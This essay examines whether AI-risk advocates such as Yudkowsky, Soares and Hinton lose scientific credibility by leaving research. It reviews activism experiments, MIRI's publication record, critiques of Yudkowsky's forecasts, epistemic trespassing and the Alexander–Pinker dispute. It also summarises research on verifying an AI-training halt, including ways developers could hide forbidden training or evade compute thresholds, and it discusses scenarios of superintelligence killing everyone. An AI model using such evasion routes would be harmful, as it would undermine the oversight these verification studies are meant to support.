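Experiments have found mixed effects of activism on scientists' credibility. In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025), 2,856 Americans considered an environmental scientist no less credible for joining a protest, but the scientist's involvement also didn't reduce their support for oil and gas drilling. *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism* reports two experiments, with 491 and 636 participants, in which people rated activist climate scientists as less competent and more hypocritical than non-activist colleagues. The loss of perceived competence was slight for conventional activism and didn't make the scientist less persuasive. Civil disobedience also lowered trust in the scientist's field.

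Advocacy can even increase a scientist's credibility. van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, showed 996 Dutch adults an article in which a fictional professor explained why replacing garden tiles with plants is good for the climate. In one version he also urged readers to do it and said he had removed his own tiles. Readers of that version found him slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and concerned about society. But gardens are an uncontroversial subject, and people who cared little about climate change tended to find him less credible when he advocated.

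van Sebille and colleagues think it may have helped that the professor practised what he preached. They cite earlier work by Attari and colleagues, who found that climate scientists lose credibility if they have a large carbon footprint. The equivalent in AI would be a researcher who warns that superintelligence could kill everyone while helping to build it. Coxon removed that inconsistency when he resigned from Anthropic, so leaving research may have gained him some credibility.

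Policymakers may react differently from these volunteers. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke describes a petition about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence plan. He argues that the petition deprived the country of an independent scientific assessment of the plan, because politicians could have dismissed advice from an institution that seemed to have already taken a side. MIRI has publicly called for a halt, so officials who want a neutral adviser on AI risk are likely to look elsewhere.

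The scientists who advocated in these experiments did not give up their research, so the results don't show whether stopping research reduces credibility. The participants were mostly members of the public, who seldom notice whether someone is still publishing, while machine-learning researchers are more likely to notice.

### What MIRI's earlier papers had earned

Yudkowsky and Soares had gained little standing among machine-learning researchers through MIRI's mathematics. Open Philanthropy summarised its reviewers' opinion of the papers it examined in 2016 as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made real progress. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, still called the reviews a very valuable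 record of how experts responded. If MIRI was right, the low ratings are weak evidence against the mathematics, but they are still good evidence about its reputation, because most researchers would spend even less time on the papers than the paid reviewers did.

Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It thought this had made many mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Some researchers were thus already discounting MIRI's warnings in 2016, when MIRI still mainly did technical research.

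The reception of *Logical Induction* is the best evidence that MIRI's mathematics could win respect. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), a machine-learning researcher widely regarded in the field as outstanding reviewed the work very positively. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Largely because of this review, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although it remained sceptical after consulting its advisers as a group. More papers of that quality might have won over a few more eminent researchers, but probably not the field as a whole.

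MIRI then made such recognition harder to get by keeping its results private by default. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that this policy covered its research overall. The policy did not put off its main funder, Open Philanthropy (2019), which recommended another $2.65 million over two years. That was in February 2019, about three months after MIRI explained the policy in public. But most researchers, unlike a funder, cannot question staff in private and can judge only what they can read. MIRI published so little from 2018 onwards that it had hardly any recent work to support its standing by the time it turned to advocacy.

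MIRI may have lost some donor support by moving from research to advocacy. When it launched a fundraiser in late 2025, its first in six years, it said it did not know how many past funders would also support its communications and governance work. It aimed for $6 million and raised about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. Some donors may have preferred the old research, but the target was also ambitious, and MIRI had no recent fundraiser to base it on.

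Yudkowsky and Soares would have had to start a different kind of research to earn much more respect from machine-learning researchers. MIRI had announced a machine-learning agenda in May 2016, alongside its mathematical one. Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI would add much through the new agenda, because it might have less of an advantage in work that overlapped with the mainstream. Yudkowsky and Soares would have been entering the field late and competing with people who had trained in it for years. Continuing with the mathematics would have been easier but would have done little to answer critics who say the two men have never worked on neural networks.

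### Advocates who still publish

Bengio still does technical research. Mila (2026) lists him as a co-author of *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators*, which was among the top 2% of papers accepted for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Boltzmann generators are neural networks that sample the likely states of a physical system, such as the shapes a molecule can take. The paper makes it hard to claim that Bengio has lost touch with deep learning, but it offers no evidence about extinction, and LeCun rejects his warnings anyway.

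Krueger's experience suggests that doing research can also help advocates by giving them access to other researchers. He argued for years with Bengio, his former teacher, about the risk of extinction, and had almost given up before Bengio became seriously worried. When Krueger later asked what would have convinced him sooner, Bengio said that Krueger should have talked to him more. Krueger's record evidently did not make his warning persuasive by itself, even to a former teacher. But working in the same field gave him many chances to repeat it and to hear Bengio's objections. An outsider would have found those chances much harder to get.

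Lawmakers have given less weight to advocates' research backgrounds. Krueger and MIRI's Bourgon both testified at the Canadian hearings, though Krueger's publications may have made his testimony more convincing.

### Research on how to verify a halt

MIRI has meanwhile begun producing another kind of technical research. Its governance team studies how countries could check whether others are keeping an agreement to restrict AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers the team had at an ICML workshop in July 2026.

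Naci Cankaya's paper won the workshop's best paper award. Suppose a data centre is allowed to run existing AI models but not to train new ones. An inspector could check this by taking some of the inputs the operator says it gave a model, running them again on a separate machine and comparing the results. But computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. If the inspector has to accept approximate matches, the operator can hide information in the small discrepancies. Cankaya showed that most of the apparent randomness comes from how the operator has arranged its hardware and software. An inspector who knows the arrangement can reproduce the results exactly, even on different hardware.

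Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari worked on detecting forbidden AI training without reading the data on a chip. Chips use memory and power differently when they train a model than when they run one or simulate physics, so they built a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to recognise training from measurements of memory and power use. They also described how to build classifiers that could detect training disguised as something else. A paper by Aaron Scher considers more than 20 ways to verify limits on AI research itself, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code. Scher concluded that protecting whistleblowers would be among the easiest to introduce, because it needs no new technology.

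Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, published a serious weakness in the halt that MIRI favours. In Rahman's simulation, a developer spread training across many small clusters of chips, each too small for regulators to monitor. With less than $4 billion of hardware, the developer could exceed 10²⁶ operations, the highest threshold that any current regulation uses. This makes a halt harder to enforce. Rahman's publication of this result gives some reason to doubt that MIRI would reach the same conclusions whatever the evidence. The reason is limited, because Rahman also argued for countermeasures, such as tracking chips, that MIRI already favours.

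Some of this work comes close to empirical machine-learning research, because it measures what real chips do when they train or run models. But it will probably do little for MIRI's reputation in the wider field. ICML workshop papers generally carry less prestige than main-conference papers, of which Mila alone had 82 that year. The workshop was only in its second year, and *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei's proposal for it, noted that technical AI governance still lacked a consistent venue of its own. The papers also concern whether governments could enforce a halt, so they don't directly support the forecast that superintelligence would kill everyone. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares wrote any of the six.

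Officials may care more about enforcement than about prestige. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI said that people in government and at think tanks, whom it did not name, found the team's reports useful and that some had called them top of their class. The Scientific Advisory Board of the UN Secretary-General also invited Scher to speak on an expert panel about verification, and the team took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025. This is better evidence that officials were willing to consult MIRI on a technical subject after its change of focus, but it does not show that they accepted its advice.

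### Who loses most by leaving

The loss is greatest for someone in the middle of an empirical research programme. A researcher who tests whether new models deceive their users can give sceptical colleagues results to check, which the researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot repeatedly asked for. If that person leaves to campaign, the results stop unless somebody else takes over the work. A researcher who leaves an AI company also loses access to unreleased models and may be unable to discuss what they saw there. These losses grow as the field moves on, and any credibility gained by resigning probably fades.

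Hinton had less to give up by leaving research. He keeps the credit for his work on backpropagation, and he has said he was finding technical research harder before he left Google. A few more papers would have added little to his record, though writing them might have kept him better informed about current models.

Yudkowsky and Soares lost even less credibility, because most machine-learning researchers had not valued the work they stopped doing. The colleague who disagreed with MIRI's new strategy wanted it to hire more empirical researchers, which would probably have done more for its standing in the field than keeping the two men on mathematical research.

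## Whether the discount is justified

Researchers who give Yudkowsky's and Soares's warnings less weight may be prejudiced, or they may be making good use of evidence about how reliable the two men are. Their reasoning, set out in full, might go like this:

1. Experiments correct mistaken theories.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares formed their views before deep learning, and have run no experiments that could correct them.
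3. People outside the work miss things that practitioners know.
4. Their confidence therefore deserves less weight than a practitioner's would.

Experiments correct mistaken theories, but Yudkowsky can read the results without running the experiments himself. He still misses the failed attempts that laboratories never publish and the regular experience of getting unexpected results. That experience may make people less sure of themselves, so his lack of it is a reason to doubt his certainty more than his reasoning.

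The second premise fits Yudkowsky much better than Soares, who joined MIRI in 2014, two years after Hinton's image-recognition system won over much of the field. People can also keep an old worry after working closely with the technology. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before entering the technology industry. Amodei went on to do safety research on deep learning at OpenAI and is still worried.

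Practitioners know things that outsiders miss, but this knowledge does not lead them to dismiss the danger. Alexander reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, more than half of the 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who ignored Yudkowsky and Soares and deferred to the typical researcher would still have good reason to be alarmed. The argument for a discount can lower a listener's estimate of the risk from near-certainty to around 10%, but not to zero.

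### Yudkowsky's past forecasts

An advocate's forecasting record is more direct evidence of reliability than their career history. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky had recently written that extinction was virtually certain, and Garfinkel worried that readers were adopting this view because of who held it. He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the level of risk any more than they would to another intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

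Garfinkel chose six examples and openly called them cherry-picked. He considered the first two fairly clear-cut and the next three disputable.

| Yudkowsky's forecast or judgement | Garfinkel's criticism | Reply or later qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default cause extinction | It was wrong, and it closely resembles his present forecast about AI | He was only about 20 |
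| 2001: his small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | He was wrong about the date and overrated his own designs | Garfinkel had not read some of these designs properly |
| 2008: a few programmers with little computing power could suddenly build an AI that takes over the world | Progress has needed vast amounts of computing power and data | His opponent in the debate also backed an approach that failed |
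| Early 2010s: the chance of doom was about 50% | The arguments had large gaps and assumed a sudden takeoff | Garfinkel later stressed that experts had not agreed to reject a sudden takeoff |
| 2016: a theorem about rational choice supports the case for AI risk | The theorem implies little about how real AI systems will behave | Garfinkel later said he might drop this example |
| He has not publicly taken account of this mixed record | This makes his current judgement less trustworthy | He has disavowed his work from before 2003, though mainly because it neglected alignment |

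The nanotechnology forecast provoked the most argument about fairness. One critic compared it to a silly high-school essay that anyone might have written. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. A defender thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for acting on an unusual belief. That may reflect well on his character, but it does not make the forecast more accurate.

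The 2008 forecast is more relevant, because it concerned AI and Yudkowsky was in his late twenties. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team would have a few deep insights and write a program clever enough to rewrite itself. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by a factor of 10²⁰ in a week, Yudkowsky thought this plausible only at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge, and Garfinkel thinks the following decade fitted Hanson's side better. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to build intelligence out of hand-written facts, which now looks like a dead end.

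The 2016 example concerns a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions will act as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score. Yudkowsky used reasoning of this kind to introduce the dangers of advanced AI. Garfinkel agreed with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, that people can infer little or nothing from the theorem about what a future AI will do. After the discussion, he accepted that there was a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's use of it.

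Garfinkel also conceded that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and developed many of the original arguments, and that he had never properly weighed this against Yudkowsky's bad forecasts. He said he should have either defended his conclusion about deference in more detail or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. A commenter added that the only two clear failures came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career, so they could not show a lifelong pattern.

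Garfinkel still denied that being early makes someone a good judge of probability. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and some are early only because they are too confident.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that a mixed record is the price of doing original work. People with cleaner records have often just made fewer bold claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but would correct for this and then still give him substantial weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research, while everyone else in the field gives them 10%. A listener who thinks Yudkowsky twice as confident as he should be can halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the total weight:

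*0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%*

The answer is about twice what the listener would believe if they ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a twofold difference would seldom change a decision about which research to fund. Shah disagreed, because a funder who fully adopted Yudkowsky's views would make very different choices. If AI were 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction from an engineered pandemic would matter in only one in 10,000 possible futures. But Ngo's point seems sound for a legislator considering a halt, since most people would already find a 20% chance of extinction intolerable.

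The review justifies treating Yudkowsky's probabilities with caution, but it is poor evidence that leaving research made him less reliable. He made the 2001 forecast while trying to build an AI, and the others while he was still developing theories about how one would work. His technical work evidently did not prevent his overconfidence, and some of that work may have encouraged it. Garfinkel also thought that some people were too dismissive of Yudkowsky because they gave too much weight to his lack of traditional credentials. Shah had heard several machine-learning researchers refer to "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and worried that encountering his work first had led some people to dismiss AI risk completely.

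### What practitioners may get wrong

People who are skilled at building models can still misjudge how those models will affect the world, as Hinton's prediction about radiologists showed. Cantrill's advice to consult specialists on each step towards a catastrophe applies equally to a machine-learning researcher who assures the public that AI could never create a new pathogen.

Many researchers also know little of the literature they reject, as Field found when he asked them about instrumental convergence. A person's rejection of an argument is much weaker evidence against it if they have never read it than if they have studied it and found a mistake, no matter how many models they have trained.

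Practitioners also have a stake in continuing their work. Alexander notes that LeCun, the least worried of the three Turing Award winners, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have promoted online attacks on people who warn about AI. He accepts that well-funded groups also promote the warnings, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

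According to Alexander, experts outside the large companies are just as worried as those inside. His evidence doesn't quite establish this, because the survey he cites covers mostly academics, he gives no matching figure for company staff, and Hinton had spent a decade at Google before he spoke out. But the evidence does show that plenty of people without a company to promote take the danger seriously. Self-interest is a reason to carefully check reassurances from practitioners such as LeCun, and it would be inconsistent not to check MIRI's claims for the same reason.

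### Claims about machines that do not exist

The most important limit on practitioners' authority is that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence. Sceptics see the same fact as a reason to doubt that safety research is possible yet. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety mechanisms for superhuman AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. This objection would exclude experienced machine-learning researchers as well as Yudkowsky. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that people already use AI throughout the world, so safety research can develop alongside it, and that the field has already produced many publications.

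Their answer shows that such research is possible, but a large number of papers does not prove that any of them will help with a superintelligence. Littman objected only to proposing specific mechanisms, not to raising awareness or exploring what might happen. By his standard, Yudkowsky and Soares's work became easier to defend once they gave up designing safe AI and began warning people about AI.

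Present experiments cannot test the warning's final claim, that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but people can check some of the claims behind it. For example, the 2008 scenario implied that a small team could build a world-changing AI with little computing power, and experience has counted heavily against that.

Losing a supporting claim should normally lower an advocate's confidence. Suppose someone thinks extinction is 90% likely if AI takes off suddenly and 30% likely if it improves gradually. If they are 80% sure of a sudden takeoff, their overall estimate is:

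*0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%*

If they then see enough gradual progress to cut the chance of a sudden takeoff to 20%, the estimate should fall too:

*0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%*

Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe depends on his view that a gradual takeoff is nearly as deadly as a sudden one. Critics can reasonably ask him to defend that view separately.

He and Soares could also make their current warning easier to test. They expect training to stop controlling AI models once the models are powerful enough, but "powerful enough" can always mean slightly more powerful than the latest model. They could name some abilities in advance, such as running a company unaided, and say what failures they expect by the time models have them. A model with those abilities but without the failures would then be evidence against their warning. Their critics could likewise say which failures would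 persuade them to support a halt.

### Trespassing in both directions

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) describes "epistemic trespassers" as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills to interpret it. His leading example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it did not work.

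Ballantyne is most interested in what he calls hybridised questions, which people can answer reliably only by combining the resources of several fields. For example, the question of what killed the dinosaurs involves geology, palaeontology and the study of climate and oceans. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is surely a hybridised question too, since it involves machine learning, the theory of how agents pursue goals, computer security, biology and politics. Yudkowsky and Soares trespass when they are nearly certain how trained networks will behave, as do machine-learning researchers who are nearly certain that a hostile AI could never defeat humanity.

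People who realise they are trespassing should lower their confidence, Ballantyne argues, unless they have a good defence. He examines three:

| Defence | How an advocate might use it | How a machine-learning researcher might use it |
|---|---|---|
| The other field has nothing relevant to offer | Experiments on today's models reveal little about a superintelligence | Writing on AI risk is speculation |
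| My own field's evidence settles the matter | The theory of goal-seeking agents is enough | Experience of training models is enough |
| My skills carry over to the other field | Mathematics prepares a person to understand networks | Anyone who can build AI can foresee its effects |

Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom succeed. It is hard for an outsider to know that another field is worthless, and anyone who claims to have conclusive evidence must explain why informed people are still arguing.

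Skills do sometimes carry over. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which boys fired air guns at an underwater target, which was not where it appeared to be because water bends light. Some of the boys had first learned how this works. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. Understanding a principle helped them in a new situation, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope their theories will. But the boys had learned a correct principle, and they could see whether each shot hit.

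Becoming less confident can mean raising one's estimate of the danger. Applied fairly, Ballantyne's principle implies that someone who is 99% sure of extinction should give a lower estimate, and that Huang, who puts the chance at 0%, should give a higher one.

Advocates can also avoid trespassing by making their claims conditional. Soares could say that disaster is likely if training leaves a powerful AI with goals its makers did not intend and they cannot correct it. Machine-learning researchers could then judge whether those conditions hold. This claim would be more modest than the book's title but much less likely to attract attention.

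Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more tolerant of trespassers. They argue that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, but must also know when and to whom to defer, which includes taking specialists' opinions very seriously. Yudkowsky may not meet the second requirement. A commenter on Garfinkel's post considered Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, but complained that he did not seem to listen to other people or understand their positions well.

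Established researchers could abuse the idea of trespassing to shut out critics. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who decides who is a trespasser. Machine-learning researchers may rule that the question belongs to them, while MIRI may rule that only people who have studied its arguments count as experts. Ballantyne's definition offers some protection because it bases expertise on evidence and skill instead of job titles. It also allows outsiders to investigate whatever they like, and treats them as trespassers only when they hold confident opinions. But someone still has to judge whether an outsider has enough skill, and insiders are usually best able to do so.

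### Alexander and Pinker

In the autumn of 2026, Alexander and Steven Pinker accused each other of arguing badly about AI. Neither does machine-learning research. Alexander is a psychiatrist who helped to write *AI 2027*, and Pinker is a psychologist who has long been sceptical of AI catastrophe. By 2023, Pinker had complained that discussions of the threat were "unmoored" from several fields of knowledge, including "real AI" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* made a similar complaint about him, that he had argued about the subject for years without seeming to know basic ideas such as instrumental convergence.

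On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or repeating others' claims, that people fear AI because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, which he thought would reward clever insults more than truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, but said that attacking an idea differs from attacking a person.

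Pinker's distinction is sound, whether or not he always respected it. A speaker's sex or way of life has almost no bearing on whether a neural network will acquire dangerous goals, so neither is a good reason to discount a warning. A bad forecast about AI is relevant because it is evidence of how well the speaker understands the subject.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) examined Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 the two had discussed why GPT-3 failed at problems such as counting two trophies and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 solved them easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially, shortly before several years of very rapid progress. Garfinkel had criticized Yudkowsky in roughly the same way, and in both cases a critic chose the examples.

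Pinker has criticised Alexander's own forecasts. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his reply of 23 November, Pinker (2026) began with the scene in *AI 2027* where an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. He pointed out that *AI 2027* had, when published, named 2027 as the most likely year, which was about six weeks away when Pinker wrote, though its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. He also reported that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker dismissing such figures as "moods with decimal points".

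Neither man's record settles whether AI will kill everyone. Pinker's mistakes are a reason to distrust his predictions about what AI won't be able to do, but an AI can be much more capable than he expected and still be safe. Their dispute does show that people without a research record can hold each other to account with forecasts any reader can check.

### One paragraph with two signatures

Suppose Hinton and Soares both sign the following paragraph, and different readers see it with only one of the names:

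> Engineers cannot reliably choose the goals of the neural networks they train. A superintelligence built with present methods might well kill everyone. Governments should stop companies from building one.

The wording is the same, so any difference in how much readers believe it must come from who signed it. The table shows which differences would be reasonable.

| Claim | Lay reader | Legislator | Researcher able to check the argument |
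|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers cannot reliably choose a network's goals | Trust Hinton much more | Trust Hinton more, but also ask people who train current models | No difference |
| A superintelligence might well kill everyone | Trust Hinton somewhat more | Trust Hinton somewhat more, but also ask specialists in other fields | Little difference |
| Governments should stop companies from building one | No difference | No difference | No difference |

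Lay readers cannot check what engineers are able to do, and Hinton's record makes him a much more credible source on this than Soares. His advantage shrinks when he predicts the effects of a machine that nobody has built. If a reader initially gives the forecast a 10% chance of being right, and assigns a likelihood ratio of 3 to Hinton's signature and 1.5 to Soares's, Hinton's raises the estimate to 25% and Soares's to about 14%. Part of the gap reflects what Hinton knows, and the rest arises because Soares has led an organisation devoted to this warning, so everyone would expect him to sign.

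Yudkowsky's old forecasts don't count against Soares, who did not make them. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that Soares's agreement was further evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since Soares is able and came to the subject much later. Another replied that Soares could hardly have become MIRI's director without agreeing. Both points have some force, so his agreement is some evidence for the view, but weaker evidence than the agreement of an equally able person whose job did not depend on the answer.

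A legislator has less excuse for relying on either signatory's reputation, because a committee can call witnesses and ask people who work on current models about training, biologists about pathogens and diplomats about treaties. Neither signatory has special authority on whether governments should act, which is a political question, and Hinton's work on backpropagation did not teach him how to enforce an international agreement.

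Who makes the argument should matter least to a researcher who can follow it, because that researcher can judge it without relying on its author's authority. A little extra trust in Hinton may be reasonable on the forecast, where some steps still depend on judgement. But his judgement has been wrong before, and a researcher who works with the latest models may know more about them than he does.

If Hinton had stayed at Google, he would be more credible about the newest models, but not about how gradient descent works, which has not changed since he left. If Soares had gone on proving theorems at MIRI, readers would have almost no more reason to believe the paragraph. If he had instead spent those years testing whether trained models keep goals that nobody intended, and had published some results that contradicted his views, readers should trust him considerably more, because he would know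 more about networks and would have shown that evidence could change his mind.

It is reasonable for a busy researcher to skip an argument because Soares wrote it. But that researcher has not checked the argument, and so should claim no more authority on this question than any other well-informed reader.
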